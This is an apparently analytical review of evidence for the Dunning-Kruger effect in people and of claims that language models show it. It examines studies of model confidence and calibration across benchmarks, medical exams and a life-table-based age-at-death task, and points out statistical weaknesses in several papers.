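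On average, people underestimated their scores. They scored 77.5 and estimated 62.4, on a scale where 0 meant guessing and 100 meant a perfect result. The best performers underestimated themselves by more than the worst performers overestimated themselves, as Burson and colleagues had found on hard tasks. When people estimated their rank instead, their average estimate was the 58th percentile, and the results showed the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern.

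Dunning makes the fair point that the misjudgments exist whatever causes them. Among more than 1,100 medical students on a course in obstetrics and gynaecology, those who got a D+ or lower on the final exam had expected a B− on average, while those who got an A had expected a B+. A hospital that relies on trainees to know when they need help has a problem either way. I would therefore treat the first claim as established for many ordinary tests, though how far the weakest people overestimate themselves depends on how hard the test feels and on whether they judge a score or a rank.

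### Looking for a bend in the line

If everyone is equally imprecise and equally optimistic about their own skill, self-estimates should rise with skill in roughly a straight line. If less skilled people have less insight into their skill, their estimates should follow it less closely. The line would then be flatter at the bottom than at the top, and the estimates of less skilled people would be scattered more widely around it.

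In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) had people from the general community rate their own intelligence and then take an intelligence test. They checked for a bend in the line relating self-ratings to test scores by adding the square of the test score to the regression. They checked for unequal scatter with the Glejser test, which measures whether the typical distance from the line changes as scores rise. Neither analysis gave significant evidence that people of low ability judged themselves less accurately.

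The test for a bend relies heavily on the self-rating scale. According to a description quoted in *The Dunning-Kruger of disproving Dunning-Kruger*, an online critique, people marked one of 25 columns, in five groups labelled from "very low" to "very high". Nobody knows how many IQ points people think separate one column from the next, and if the steps are unequal, converting ratings to IQ points can bend a straight line or straighten a bent one. Researchers, including Gignac, have since raised doubts about the Glejser test as well. There is also some sign of unequal scatter. Nuhfer, himself a critic of the effect, told the McGill article's author that experts misjudge themselves over a narrower range than novices do, although a test's upper limit could also produce that pattern.

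Studies with larger samples have since found a curved relationship between measured and self-assessed ability. In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) describe a 2023 study by Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden that found a modest effect in a nationally representative American survey. That study had only two questions about self-rated intelligence, so Adamecz and colleagues looked for better measures. They used data on 4,429 people from a study of British children born in one week of 1970, who took 18 ability tests between the ages of 5 and 16 and answered seven self-assessment questions, such as whether they thought they were clever. Averaging so many tests makes the ability scores depend much less on luck.

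A straight line explained 25.0% of the variation in self-assessment and a curve explained 27.6%. The gain is small, but the curve is quite pronounced. Its coefficients imply that a one standard deviation difference in ability goes with a difference of about 0.3 in self-assessment among children well below average and about 0.8 among those well above it. Girls rated themselves about 0.3 standard deviations lower than equally able boys, but their curve had much the same shape, so a group can be more modest without having more insight.

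A curve can also have other causes. The self-assessment index has a lowest possible value, and tests may measure ability less reliably at the extremes. Adamecz and colleagues still found a curve overall after dropping the top and bottom tenth of the sample, although among boys alone it was no longer statistically distinguishable from a straight line. Teachers had also been telling the children for years how good they were at school, so rating themselves was different from judging their answers on a test. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, describes the effect as a negligible influence on a limited segment of the population.

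The most direct attempt to turn the shape of the line into evidence about insight came in 2021 from Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*. Like Moore and Healy, they assume that people combine what they expected beforehand with their impression of how the test went. They add a number, ε, for how often someone is wrong about whether an answer is right. If p is the chance of answering a question correctly, then

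chance of believing the answer is right = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

If people misjudge whether an answer is right 40% of the time (ε = 0.4), someone who gets 30% of questions right will believe they got 46% right, and someone who gets 80% right will believe they got 56%. A 50-point difference in performance becomes a 10-point difference in what people believe they scored. A sensible person gives such poor evidence little weight, so low performers overestimate themselves and high performers underestimate themselves even when ε is the same for everyone.

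Jansen and colleagues compared this version with one in which ε is larger for people with lower scores, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation implies. They reran two of the 1999 studies online, with 3,515 people answering 20 grammar questions and 3,543 answering 20 logic questions. When they plotted the results by quarter, the two versions looked almost the same, so the famous chart is a poor way to settle this dispute. But when they used every individual score, the version with unequal insight fit better in both studies, by a margin far too large to be chance.

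The difference was still small. In the best fit for grammar, ε, the chance of misjudging one's own answer, fell from 0.45 for people with no correct answers to 0.35 for those with a perfect score. For logic it fell from 0.50 to 0.35. Since 0.50 is pure guessing, even the best students are poor judges of their answers under this model. Letting ε vary reduced the squared error of the predictions by about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. Before the experiment, the researchers had calculated that if Kruger and Dunning were right, even 4,000 people per study would give only a little over an 80% chance of favouring the right version of the model.

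The better fit also doesn't show that ε is the cause. People estimated only their total score, so the model infers their insight into single answers from the curve of these estimates. Jansen and colleagues say their conclusions apply to people's general capacity to learn from their performance, not specifically to ε. Luck may also contribute. Each question had five options, so someone who guesses throughout will get about four right. Among people who guess, the difference between a score of 3 and a score of 6 is mostly luck, so we should expect them to give similar estimates however good their insight is. The model allows for guessing but still uses the score as its measure of ability.

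I think low performers probably overestimate themselves a little more than shared noise and optimism predict, at least on some tests. But the excess is much smaller than the gap in the famous chart, and detecting it takes thousands of people.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Asking unskilled people about each answer is a better way to find out whether they monitor themselves badly. In *Wise Up*, McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues (2019) did something like this with two very simple tasks, pointing at a dot and remembering where it had been. They found the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern, and people who were worse at the tasks also had less insight into their performance on each attempt. But the estimated contribution of this lack of insight to the overestimation was weak and not statistically significant.

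The Edinburgh puzzle experiment extended this to reasoning. People chose between two possible solutions to each of 90 test puzzles, then rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 4. The researchers calculated d-prime (ability at the puzzles), meta-d-prime (the ability implied by the ratings) and the M-ratio.

People who were worse at the puzzles were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The correlation between d-prime, which measures ability, and meta-d-prime, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.66. The M-ratio, which is meta-d-prime divided by d-prime, was unrelated to ability (correlation −0.13, interval −0.29 to 0.05). Weak performers had less information about which answers were right, but they seem to have used it as well as stronger performers did.

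This null result could hide a modest advantage for skilled people. The M-ratio has d-prime in its denominator, so noise in d-prime pushes the correlation downwards. McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge that one would expect a negative correlation from such a ratio. But nothing in their data suggests a large deficit.

They also found that weak performers were less confident than strong ones. The weakest performers gave an average confidence rating of about 2.3, the same as the best performers gave when they were wrong. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones need not be overconfident, because they may be equally unsure of all their answers.

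Finally, the researchers used path analysis to divide the link between skill and overestimation into separate routes. For percentile estimates, the route through people's actual performance had a strength of −0.69. Performance was bound to have a large effect, because overestimation is the estimate minus performance. The routes through metacognition added up to +0.15, which slightly counteracts the Dunning-Kruger pattern. This result is more useful, because the total should have been negative if poor insight had caused the overestimation.

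McIntosh and colleagues conclude that they have refuted Kruger and Dunning's account. I think they have refuted only half of it, the claim that poor insight leads to inflated self-estimates. The other half is the claim that judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. If that is true, we should expect the strong link they found between d-prime and meta-d-prime. They consider this trivial, since nobody can use information they don't have, and it may be, but it's still part of what Kruger and Dunning claimed in 1999.

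Dunning complains in Conversable Economist's *Interview with David Dunning of Dunning-Kruger Fame* (2024) that the critics concentrate on the first two studies of a four-study paper and ignore the 25 years of research since. Some of the later work he cites avoids the usual chart. In a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients, 36 failed the test. Only three of them realised it at first, and only 17 did after watching a video of their own performance. Luck in the score can't easily explain why the other 19 watched themselves fail and didn't see it. A fuller test would also measure how well the students who passed could judge the same videos.

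Dunning also describes a survey of 1,300 Americans in which about a third claimed to know as much about the causes of autism as doctors and scientists. This group knew the least. Noise and shared optimism can weaken the link between what people claim to know and what they know, but they can't reverse it. Something else must have caused the reversal, though it may be strong opinions about vaccines rather than lack of knowledge as such.

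A 2013 study by Williams, Dunning and Kruger suggests that systematic misconceptions could contribute to the effect. They asked people financial questions, such as how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest, and how likely they thought each answer was to be right. The correct answer is about £265. Some people assume that the money grows by £5 every year, so they answer £200 and are quite sure of it. People without a theory like this are more aware that they don't know. According to Dunning, the effect is strongest when people have such a misconception about the task.

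McIntosh and colleagues allow for the same exception. They think low competence might go together with high confidence when people consistently follow a wrong rule, but not when they have only a vague grasp of the task. This would explain why Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles showed the effect so clearly in 1999, since the weakest students probably used one mistaken method throughout. The Edinburgh puzzles left less room for that kind of mistake, because people who didn't see the pattern mostly had to guess.

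So the strongest claim holds only in part. Less skilled people do find it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones, mainly because they know less. In most of these experiments, this leaves them unsure, and their estimates move towards how well they expected to do. They become confidently wrong when they use a bad method that seems good to them.

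## Claims of a Dunning-Kruger effect in language models

Most researchers who report a Dunning-Kruger effect in language models give several models the same questions and compare each model's confidence with its accuracy. They usually find that the weakest models are the most overconfident. Studies of people can produce much the same pattern even if everyone is equally bad at judging their own performance, so the pattern can't show by itself that weak models are worse at judging their answers.

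### Self-knowledge on familiar and new tasks

The first large study of the subject, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), did not mention the Dunning-Kruger effect. It tested four models built by the AI company Anthropic, which had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researchers posed questions with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter instead of asking the models to state their confidence.

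The largest models were well calibrated in this format, and larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable relation between a model's accuracy on a task and its expected calibration error. This result might not rule out a hard-easy effect, though it seems to count against one. A model that was overconfident on the hardest tasks and underconfident on the easiest would have a large calibration error on both, and a simple correlation could miss that pattern.

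They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether their answers would be right. A model answered each trivia question 30 times, and the share of right answers became the target for its prediction. The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions separated questions it could usually answer from those it couldn't.

| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four tasks |
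|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems (GSM8k) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia only, the model's predictions were poorly calibrated on new tasks and mostly too low. Math word problems were also new to the model trained on the other four tasks, but it was overconfident on them, whereas the model trained only on trivia had been mostly underconfident. Unfamiliar tasks therefore made the predictions less reliable, but the direction of the error depended on the training. Kruger and Dunning's explanation specifically predicts overestimation.

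### GPT-4 and the first use of the label

Singh, Devkota and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "Dunning-Kruger effect" to this research in *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models*. They gave 40 questions to nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of LLaMA 2, and had each model rate its confidence from 1 to 10 before and after answering.

GPT-4 rated its confidence above 7 on every question but got 15 of the 40 wrong, which is clear overconfidence. It was also both the most accurate model and the most confident, with a mean rating of 8.9 after answering. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 had a mean rating of 7.7 and got at most 13 questions right. If the ratings are read as percentages, GPT-4 was overconfident by about 27 points and the LLaMA model by at least 44. The weaker model was more overconfident despite its lower ratings because the two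 models differed much more in accuracy than in confidence.

Half of the questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark on topics such as superstitions, misquotations and conspiracy theories. These are selected items of the kind that Gigerenzer and colleagues criticized, so they may exaggerate overconfidence. With only 40 questions, luck also typically moves a model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Singh and colleagues say that they found parallels with the Dunning-Kruger effect but did not establish that it was present.

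Later researchers have used the name "Dunning-Kruger effect" for several different things. *AssertBench* (2025) applies it informally to models that asserted facts more often when they had misjudged them under neutral wording. This usage compares what a model knows with what it doesn't, rather than strong models with weak ones. According to *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Sun and colleagues described an "inverted" Dunning-Kruger pattern in which models' confidence falls more slowly than their accuracy, which is close to what psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

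### Six models and 37 programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models more systematically, using multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, with 90 questions on the rare language Ceylon and 1,000 on Python. The models ranged from Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1.

The researchers measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model gave a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer. For relative confidence, the model was given two questions and picked the one it was more confident of answering. They converted these choices into a rating for each question, using the Elo system for ranking chess players and a similar method called TrueSkill, then rescaled the ratings so the lowest became 0 and the highest 1.

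In the researchers' charts, weak models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were far more confident than accurate, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Models were also more overconfident about rare programming languages, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, than about Python and JavaScript. The researchers conclude that the less competent a model is, the stronger its bias.

Relative confidence can't support this conclusion about models, because it shows only which questions a model is more confident about, not how confident it is. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of the questions right and a weak one gets 30%, but they always agree on which of two questions they would rather answer. Their ratings will be identical, with an average of, say, 0.5. Subtracting accuracy from that average would make the strong model look underconfident by 40 points and the weak one overconfident by 20, even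 though neither has estimated its chance of being right.

The correlations in the paper don't support the conclusion either. In those tables, "overestimation" means absolute confidence minus relative confidence, so it doesn't involve accuracy. The researchers correlate this difference with accuracy and get a positive rank correlation of 0.775. By this measure, overestimation is greater in the languages where models are more accurate, which is the reverse of the headline result. The researchers notice this and infer that absolute confidence becomes less reliable as performance improves. But the correlation can be positive simply because absolute confidence rises faster with accuracy than relative confidence does, which could happen even in a model that adjusted its confidence well to difficulty.

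The paper reports separate correlations for the 37 languages and the six models, but the two sets of figures are identical, down to the last digit of the p-values. The p-value for the rank correlation, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least that large by chance, is printed as about two in 100 million. That fits 37 languages, but with six models it would be about 0.07. Six models without ties can't have the reported rank correlation of 0.775, because the nearest possible values are 0.771 and 0.829. Someone probably copied the row for languages into the row for models, so these figures can't be used to judge whether weaker models are more biased.

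The same definition of overestimation affects the study's other results. For example, models trained on a single programming language had a correlation of 0.921, again between accuracy and the gap between two measures of confidence, though the researchers interpret it as a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect in specialised models.

The remaining evidence, the charts of absolute confidence, suggests that models are more overconfident in languages they handle less well. The comparison is between topics within one model, as in the hard-easy effect. The pattern was less apparent in the smallest models, which performed badly and were overconfident in almost every language.

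The researchers list three possible explanations for the effect: it has the same cognitive mechanism in people and models, it has different cognitive mechanisms, or it is purely statistical. Based on their results, they call for more research on the first two. The third needs attention first, because flat confidence alone would produce charts like theirs.

### Four models with almost constant confidence

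Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They asked four models 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks, for 24,000 trials in all, and had the models rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | +18.6 points | 18.5 points |
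| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | +10.6 points | 12.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | +27.0 points | 27.2 points |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | +72.4 points | 72.6 points |

Ghosh and Panday see compelling evidence of a Dunning-Kruger pattern, because the least accurate model was by far the most overconfident. But by the covariance formula for the hard-easy effect, if every model reported the same average confidence, the overconfidence score would fall by exactly one point for each additional point of accuracy. Across these four models, it falls by 1.02 points, almost exactly what equal average confidence would produce.

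Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model but was more overconfident than Claude Haiku 4.5, so Ghosh and Panday aren't quite right when they also write that calibration got progressively better in the stronger models. Any claim about how overconfidence varies with a model's ability depends on only four models, even though they gave 24,000 answers.

Kimi K2 affects the result especially strongly because the other three models are within 10 points of each other in accuracy. The results on the individual benchmarks give reason to doubt Kimi K2's scores. Each cell shows accuracy, then mean confidence.

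| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 82.1%, 99.9% | 80.1%, 87.9% | 62.0%, 96.9% | 39.3%, 95.4% |
| ARC (science) | 92.0%, 99.9% | 92.6%, 93.7% | 88.3%, 99.5% | 43.6%, 98.1% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 89.4%, 98.4% | 82.9%, 74.0% | 76.0%, 95.8% | 6.6%, 91.6% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.3%, 99.9% | 45.9%, 88.2% | 57.2%, 99.5% | 3.9%, 97.9% |

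HellaSwag offers four endings for each sentence, so guessing gets about 25% right. With 1,500 questions, luck would typically move that result by only about one percentage point. Kimi K2's score of 6.6% is so far below guessing that the most likely explanation is a scoring failure, such as a program that could not read the format of the model's answers. Each correct answer wrongly marked as an error would have made the model look more overconfident.

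The reported spread of the confidence ratings is also wrong for two of the models. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings with a mean of m vary most when every rating is either 0 or 100, so the standard deviation can't be larger than

√(m × (100 − m))

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a mean of 99.5, the limit is about 7 points, but Ghosh and Panday report 16.1. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the limit is about 35, but they report 41.0, which they take as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question. Either the calculation is wrong or the data contain ratings outside the scale, and in the second case the means would be unreliable too.

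If the other accuracy figures are roughly right, overconfidence depended more on the benchmark than on which of the three remaining models was tested. The three models were overconfident by an average of about 7 points on ARC and HellaSwag, and about 41 points on TriviaQA. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same overconfidence score on TriviaQA, +42.3 points, although Claude Haiku was 11 points less accurate. On HellaSwag, Claude Haiku was underconfident by 9 points. Judging how far to trust a model's confidence may therefore require knowing more about the task than about the model's general ability.

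Luck in the test scores explains much less here than in studies of people. A human participant may answer 20 questions, but with 6,000 questions luck typically moves a model's accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Linear dependency is therefore less of a difficulty than the similar confidence reported by models of very different ability. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that models typically rate their confidence between 80 and 100, often in steps of five, and suggests that they may be imitating how people express confidence. If most models' ratings come from the same few high numbers, the least accurate models will be the most overconfident.

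### Twelve models on medical licensing questions

The best evidence for more than this comes from medicine. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, along with two rewordings of each question. Each model had to divide 100% confidence among four answer options. The last column shows how much more confident each model was when it was right than when it was wrong.

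| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | −4.3 points | +3.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | −10.8 | +5.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.7% | 68.5% | −3.2 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | +18.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | −6.1 | +5.9 |
| Llama OpenBio | 59.2% | 77.9% | +18.7 | −0.4 |
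| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | +27.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | −0.1 | +2.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 50.6% | 84.3% | +33.7 | +2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | +33.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 80.0% | +31.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | +29.5 | −1.9 |

In the study by Omar and colleagues, the weaker models tended to be more confident in absolute terms. They report a correlation of −0.40 between accuracy and confidence in correct answers. Across the models in the table, mean confidence falls by about 0.5 points for each additional point of accuracy, so the overconfidence score falls by about 1.5 points, compared with 1 point if confidence were constant.

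However, the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. A correlation of −0.40 among 12 models would have a p-value of about 0.2. The reported value is consistent with a calculation that used 60 data points, one for each model in each specialty, but the five results from each model are not independent. If each model counts once, the 95% interval for the slope of the overconfidence score runs from about −2.1 to −0.8, which includes −1, the slope that constant confidence would produce.

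Comparing models from the same family removes some of the differences in how developers train them. Llama-3-70B was 15 points more accurate than Llama-3-8B and 23 points less confident. Qwen2-72B was 12 points more accurate than Qwen2-7B and 18 points less confident. But GPT-4 was 17 points more accurate than GPT-3.5 and slightly more confident. OpenAI's models became much less confident only with GPT-4o.

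The two pairs that differ mainly in size come closest in these studies to a real Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which the weaker model is also more confident. But a small model may put most of its confidence on one option because it is bad at following instructions to divide 100% among four options, rather than because it fails to detect its mistakes.

### Whether weaker models are worse at spotting their mistakes

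A model's average confidence can't show whether weakness causes poor self-monitoring. For that, researchers need to know which answers the model is confident in.

On the medical questions, weaker models seemed to be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The six most accurate models were about 3 points more confident when right than when wrong, while the six least accurate showed almost no difference. Three of the four weakest were slightly more confident when wrong. But even the best models' confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. If the confidence ratings followed bell curves with the spreads that Omar and colleagues report, GPT-4o's AUROC would be about 0.60.

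Other studies don't show the same relation with ability. In Ghosh and Panday's data, the correlation between confidence and correctness was weakest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, at 0.01. For Kimi K2 it was 0.10, though the doubts about that model's scores apply here too. Gemini's low correlation may not mean it had less insight, because when a model reports nearly 100% confidence every time, there is almost no variation to correlate with correctness.

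*Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* compared eight models. After a correction for guessing, the first version of Gemini had the lowest accuracy, 19%, and ChatGPT-5 the highest, 79%. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.18 for Gemini, the highest reported for any model, and −0.09 for ChatGPT-5. Neither correlation was statistically significant, so the study does not support the claim that the weak model had less insight, nor does it give good reason to think it had more.

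Kadavath and colleagues made the best-controlled comparison, because their four models differed in size but had the same design and training. Larger models were usually better at judging whether their own answers were right. It was also easier for models of every size to classify small models' answers as right or wrong than large models' answers. This complicates comparisons between strong and weak models, because a weak model's mistakes may be more obvious, which would make its own work easier to judge.

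Even if strong models consistently judged their own answers better than weak models do, that would not be enough to establish a Dunning-Kruger effect. As with people, researchers would first have to correct for ability at the task, for example with the M-ratio.

### Training as another source of overconfidence

Models also differ in ways that have little to do with ability. Developers usually train a model first to predict text and then to follow instructions and hold conversations. In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that versions of their models that had gone through this second stage were very poorly calibrated. Flattening all the models' probabilities by the same amount largely fixed this on three benchmarks, which suggests that the second stage had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

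Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models with publicly available weights and found that they gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that appeared to come from the user. Changing the conversation format to present the model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence without changing the model's knowledge. A weak model could therefore be more overconfident than a strong one because its developer trained it differently or because the researchers used a different format.

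If lack of ability were the main cause of overconfidence, more capable models should be less overconfident, whoever makes them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that more capable Claude models tended to be better at predicting which tasks they could solve, but found no such trend among Llama and GPT models. All the models were overconfident and remained so after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less overconfident with experience.

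Newer models still vary in this way. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), researchers asked models to name the author of a text and state their confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time, with a mean confidence of 43%. This was far too high but much lower than the 80 to 100% that earlier models typically reported, so its confidence may have partly reflected the difficulty of the task. Claude models tended to be underconfident. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek and 3.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

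The code-model study suggests a better way to test the causal claim, which is to train models in different ways and check whether every method that improves performance also improves a model's ability to judge its own work. If some training made a model better at programming but no better at recognising its mistakes, the two abilities would be more separate than Kruger and Dunning's explanation implies.

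## Language models' confidence when only the difficulty changes

Three of the models that Ghosh and Panday tested were much more overconfident on trivia questions than on two easier benchmarks. That looks like a hard-easy effect, but benchmarks also differ in their subjects, the number of answer options and how their makers chose the questions. To isolate the effect of difficulty, researchers have to vary it within a single task.

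Michael and colleagues did this with a new question set called LifeEval, and also tested the same 11 models on five existing sets. They published their plan of analysis beforehand. Across all six sets, mean stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. (Their results for individual models imply lower levels, about 81% and 72% when every question counts equally, but the same gap of 9 points.)

### What else differs between benchmarks

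The table shows averages over the 11 models.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | science questions, four options | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | reading comprehension, four options | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | true-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | logic puzzles, five options | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
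| HaluEval | judging ready-made answers | 52% | 69% | +17 |

Models were generally underconfident on the sets where they did best and overconfident on the others. But how over- or underconfident they were clearly depended on something besides accuracy. Models did about equally well on SciQ and SAT-EN, yet they were more than twice as underconfident on SAT-EN's reading questions. On BoolQ they got 82% right and were overconfident, while people in the 1977 experiments were already underconfident at that level of accuracy.

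HaluEval shouldn't count as a hard set. The model receives a question and an answer, which is false about half the time, and states how likely the answer is to be right. The 52% is the share of these answers that are true, so it would be the same even for a model that spotted every false one.

The LSAT-AR average combines four models that got 95% to 97% of the puzzles right with seven that got 29% to 45%, so the same set was easy for some models and hard for others. Michael and colleagues also kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable response, which cut the set from 230 to 86. If models gave unusable responses more often on harder puzzles, the remaining puzzles are easier on average than the original set.

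Human ratings of difficulty don't solve the problem, because what is hard for people isn't always hard for models. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of eight models failed each problem in two collections of competition mathematics. The correlation between the number of failures and difficulty for people was only 0.35 in one collection and 0.54 in the other. School levels can mislead too. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3 Sonnet got 52% of college physics questions right and 49% of high-school ones.

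### Predicting an age at death

A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses how old the person will be when they die and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Widening the range makes the question easier without changing its subject or wording.

Nobody has to wait for the person to die, because a life table gives the true probability. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* starts with 100,000 births and lists how many people would still be alive at each age, given the death rates of 2022. If l(x) is the number alive at age x, the chance that someone alive at age a will die within r years of the guess k is

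[l(k − r) − l(k + r + 1)] / l(a)

Suppose a model guesses that a 25-year-old man will die at 78, and the guess counts as right if he dies within 5 years of that age, from 73 to 83. Of 97,963 men alive at 25, 64,379 reach 73 and 35,557 reach 84, so 28,822 die in between, or 29%. The same guess has an 8% chance of being right if it must be within 1 year, 55% within 10 years and 86% within 20.

The best guess for this man is 85, which has a 35% chance of being within 5 years. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the best possible guess's chance of being right, so this question's difficulty is 0.65. On average, the best guesses would have had a 56.8% chance of being right, and the models' guesses had about 53%. The models therefore mostly made reasonable guesses, but made larger errors in judging how likely those guesses were to be right.

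When a guess had to be within one year, the models' mean stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability of being correct was 9.6%. With a range of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were therefore overconfident by 24.6 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by 11.5 on the easiest. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46.

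### How much each model adjusted

For each model, Michael and colleagues calculated the slope of overconfidence on difficulty. If the model's guesses are close to the best possible ones,

slope ≈ 1 − (points of confidence gained per point of true probability)

A slope of 0 means that confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. Studies of people usually plot overconfidence against accuracy instead, so a slope of 0.6 here corresponds to −0.6 in those studies.

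The last column in the table shows how often a model's written reasoning clearly used specific values from actuarial tables.

| Model | Type | Slope | Mean stated confidence | Mean true probability | Confidence a multiple of 5% | Used table values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.053 | 57% | 54% | 29% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 0.092 | 53% | 54% | 18% | 71% |
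| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 0.180 | 53% | 54% | 90% | 0% |
| o3 | reasoning | 0.189 | 54% | 54% | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 0.192 | 64% | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 0.327 | 50% | 54% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | chat | 0.604 | 60% | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 0.782 | 64% | 53% | 100% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 0.874 | 72% | 54% | 99% | 7% |
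| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 0.941 | 60% | 48% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 0.996 | 80% | 53% | 100% | 0% |

The slope averaged 0.732 for the chat models and 0.168 for the models that developers market as reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its confidence almost fully for difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 reported about 80% confidence on average whether the questions were easy or hard.

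The slope doesn't show whether confidence is too high overall. A model that gave 53% confidence on every LifeEval question would have a slope of about 1 but almost no calibration error. Similarly, in the small study *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (2026), GPT-4o had the lowest calibration error because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy.

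The difference in slope between the reasoning and chat models may not be due to reasoning, because the two groups are not clearly distinct. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model here, yet it did as well on the logic puzzles as o3 and had almost the same slope. The two Claude Sonnet models count as reasoning models but got less than half of the puzzles right, so they may have answered without reasoning at length. Their slopes were still much lower than those of the chat models other than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also differ in size, age and training, any of which could affect the slope.

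### What LifeEval rules out

Linear dependency can't produce the LifeEval result, because the life table provides both the difficulty of each question and the true probability that each guess is correct. This also means a model can't look overconfident just because it was unlucky. Trick questions aren't a problem either, since every question has the same form and nobody picked questions for their surprising answers.

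The probabilities are exact only for imaginary people who face the death rates of 2022 for the rest of their lives. A model that allowed for improvements in medicine would give slightly different answers, but the difference would be too small to explain a confidence of 34% when the true probability is about 10%.

Errors at the ends of the scale still have a small effect. If the models' reports had as much random error as Juslin and colleagues estimated for people, that error would add 2 or 3 points of overconfidence on the hardest questions and a similar amount of underconfidence on the easiest. The models were overconfident by 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by 11 points on the easiest.

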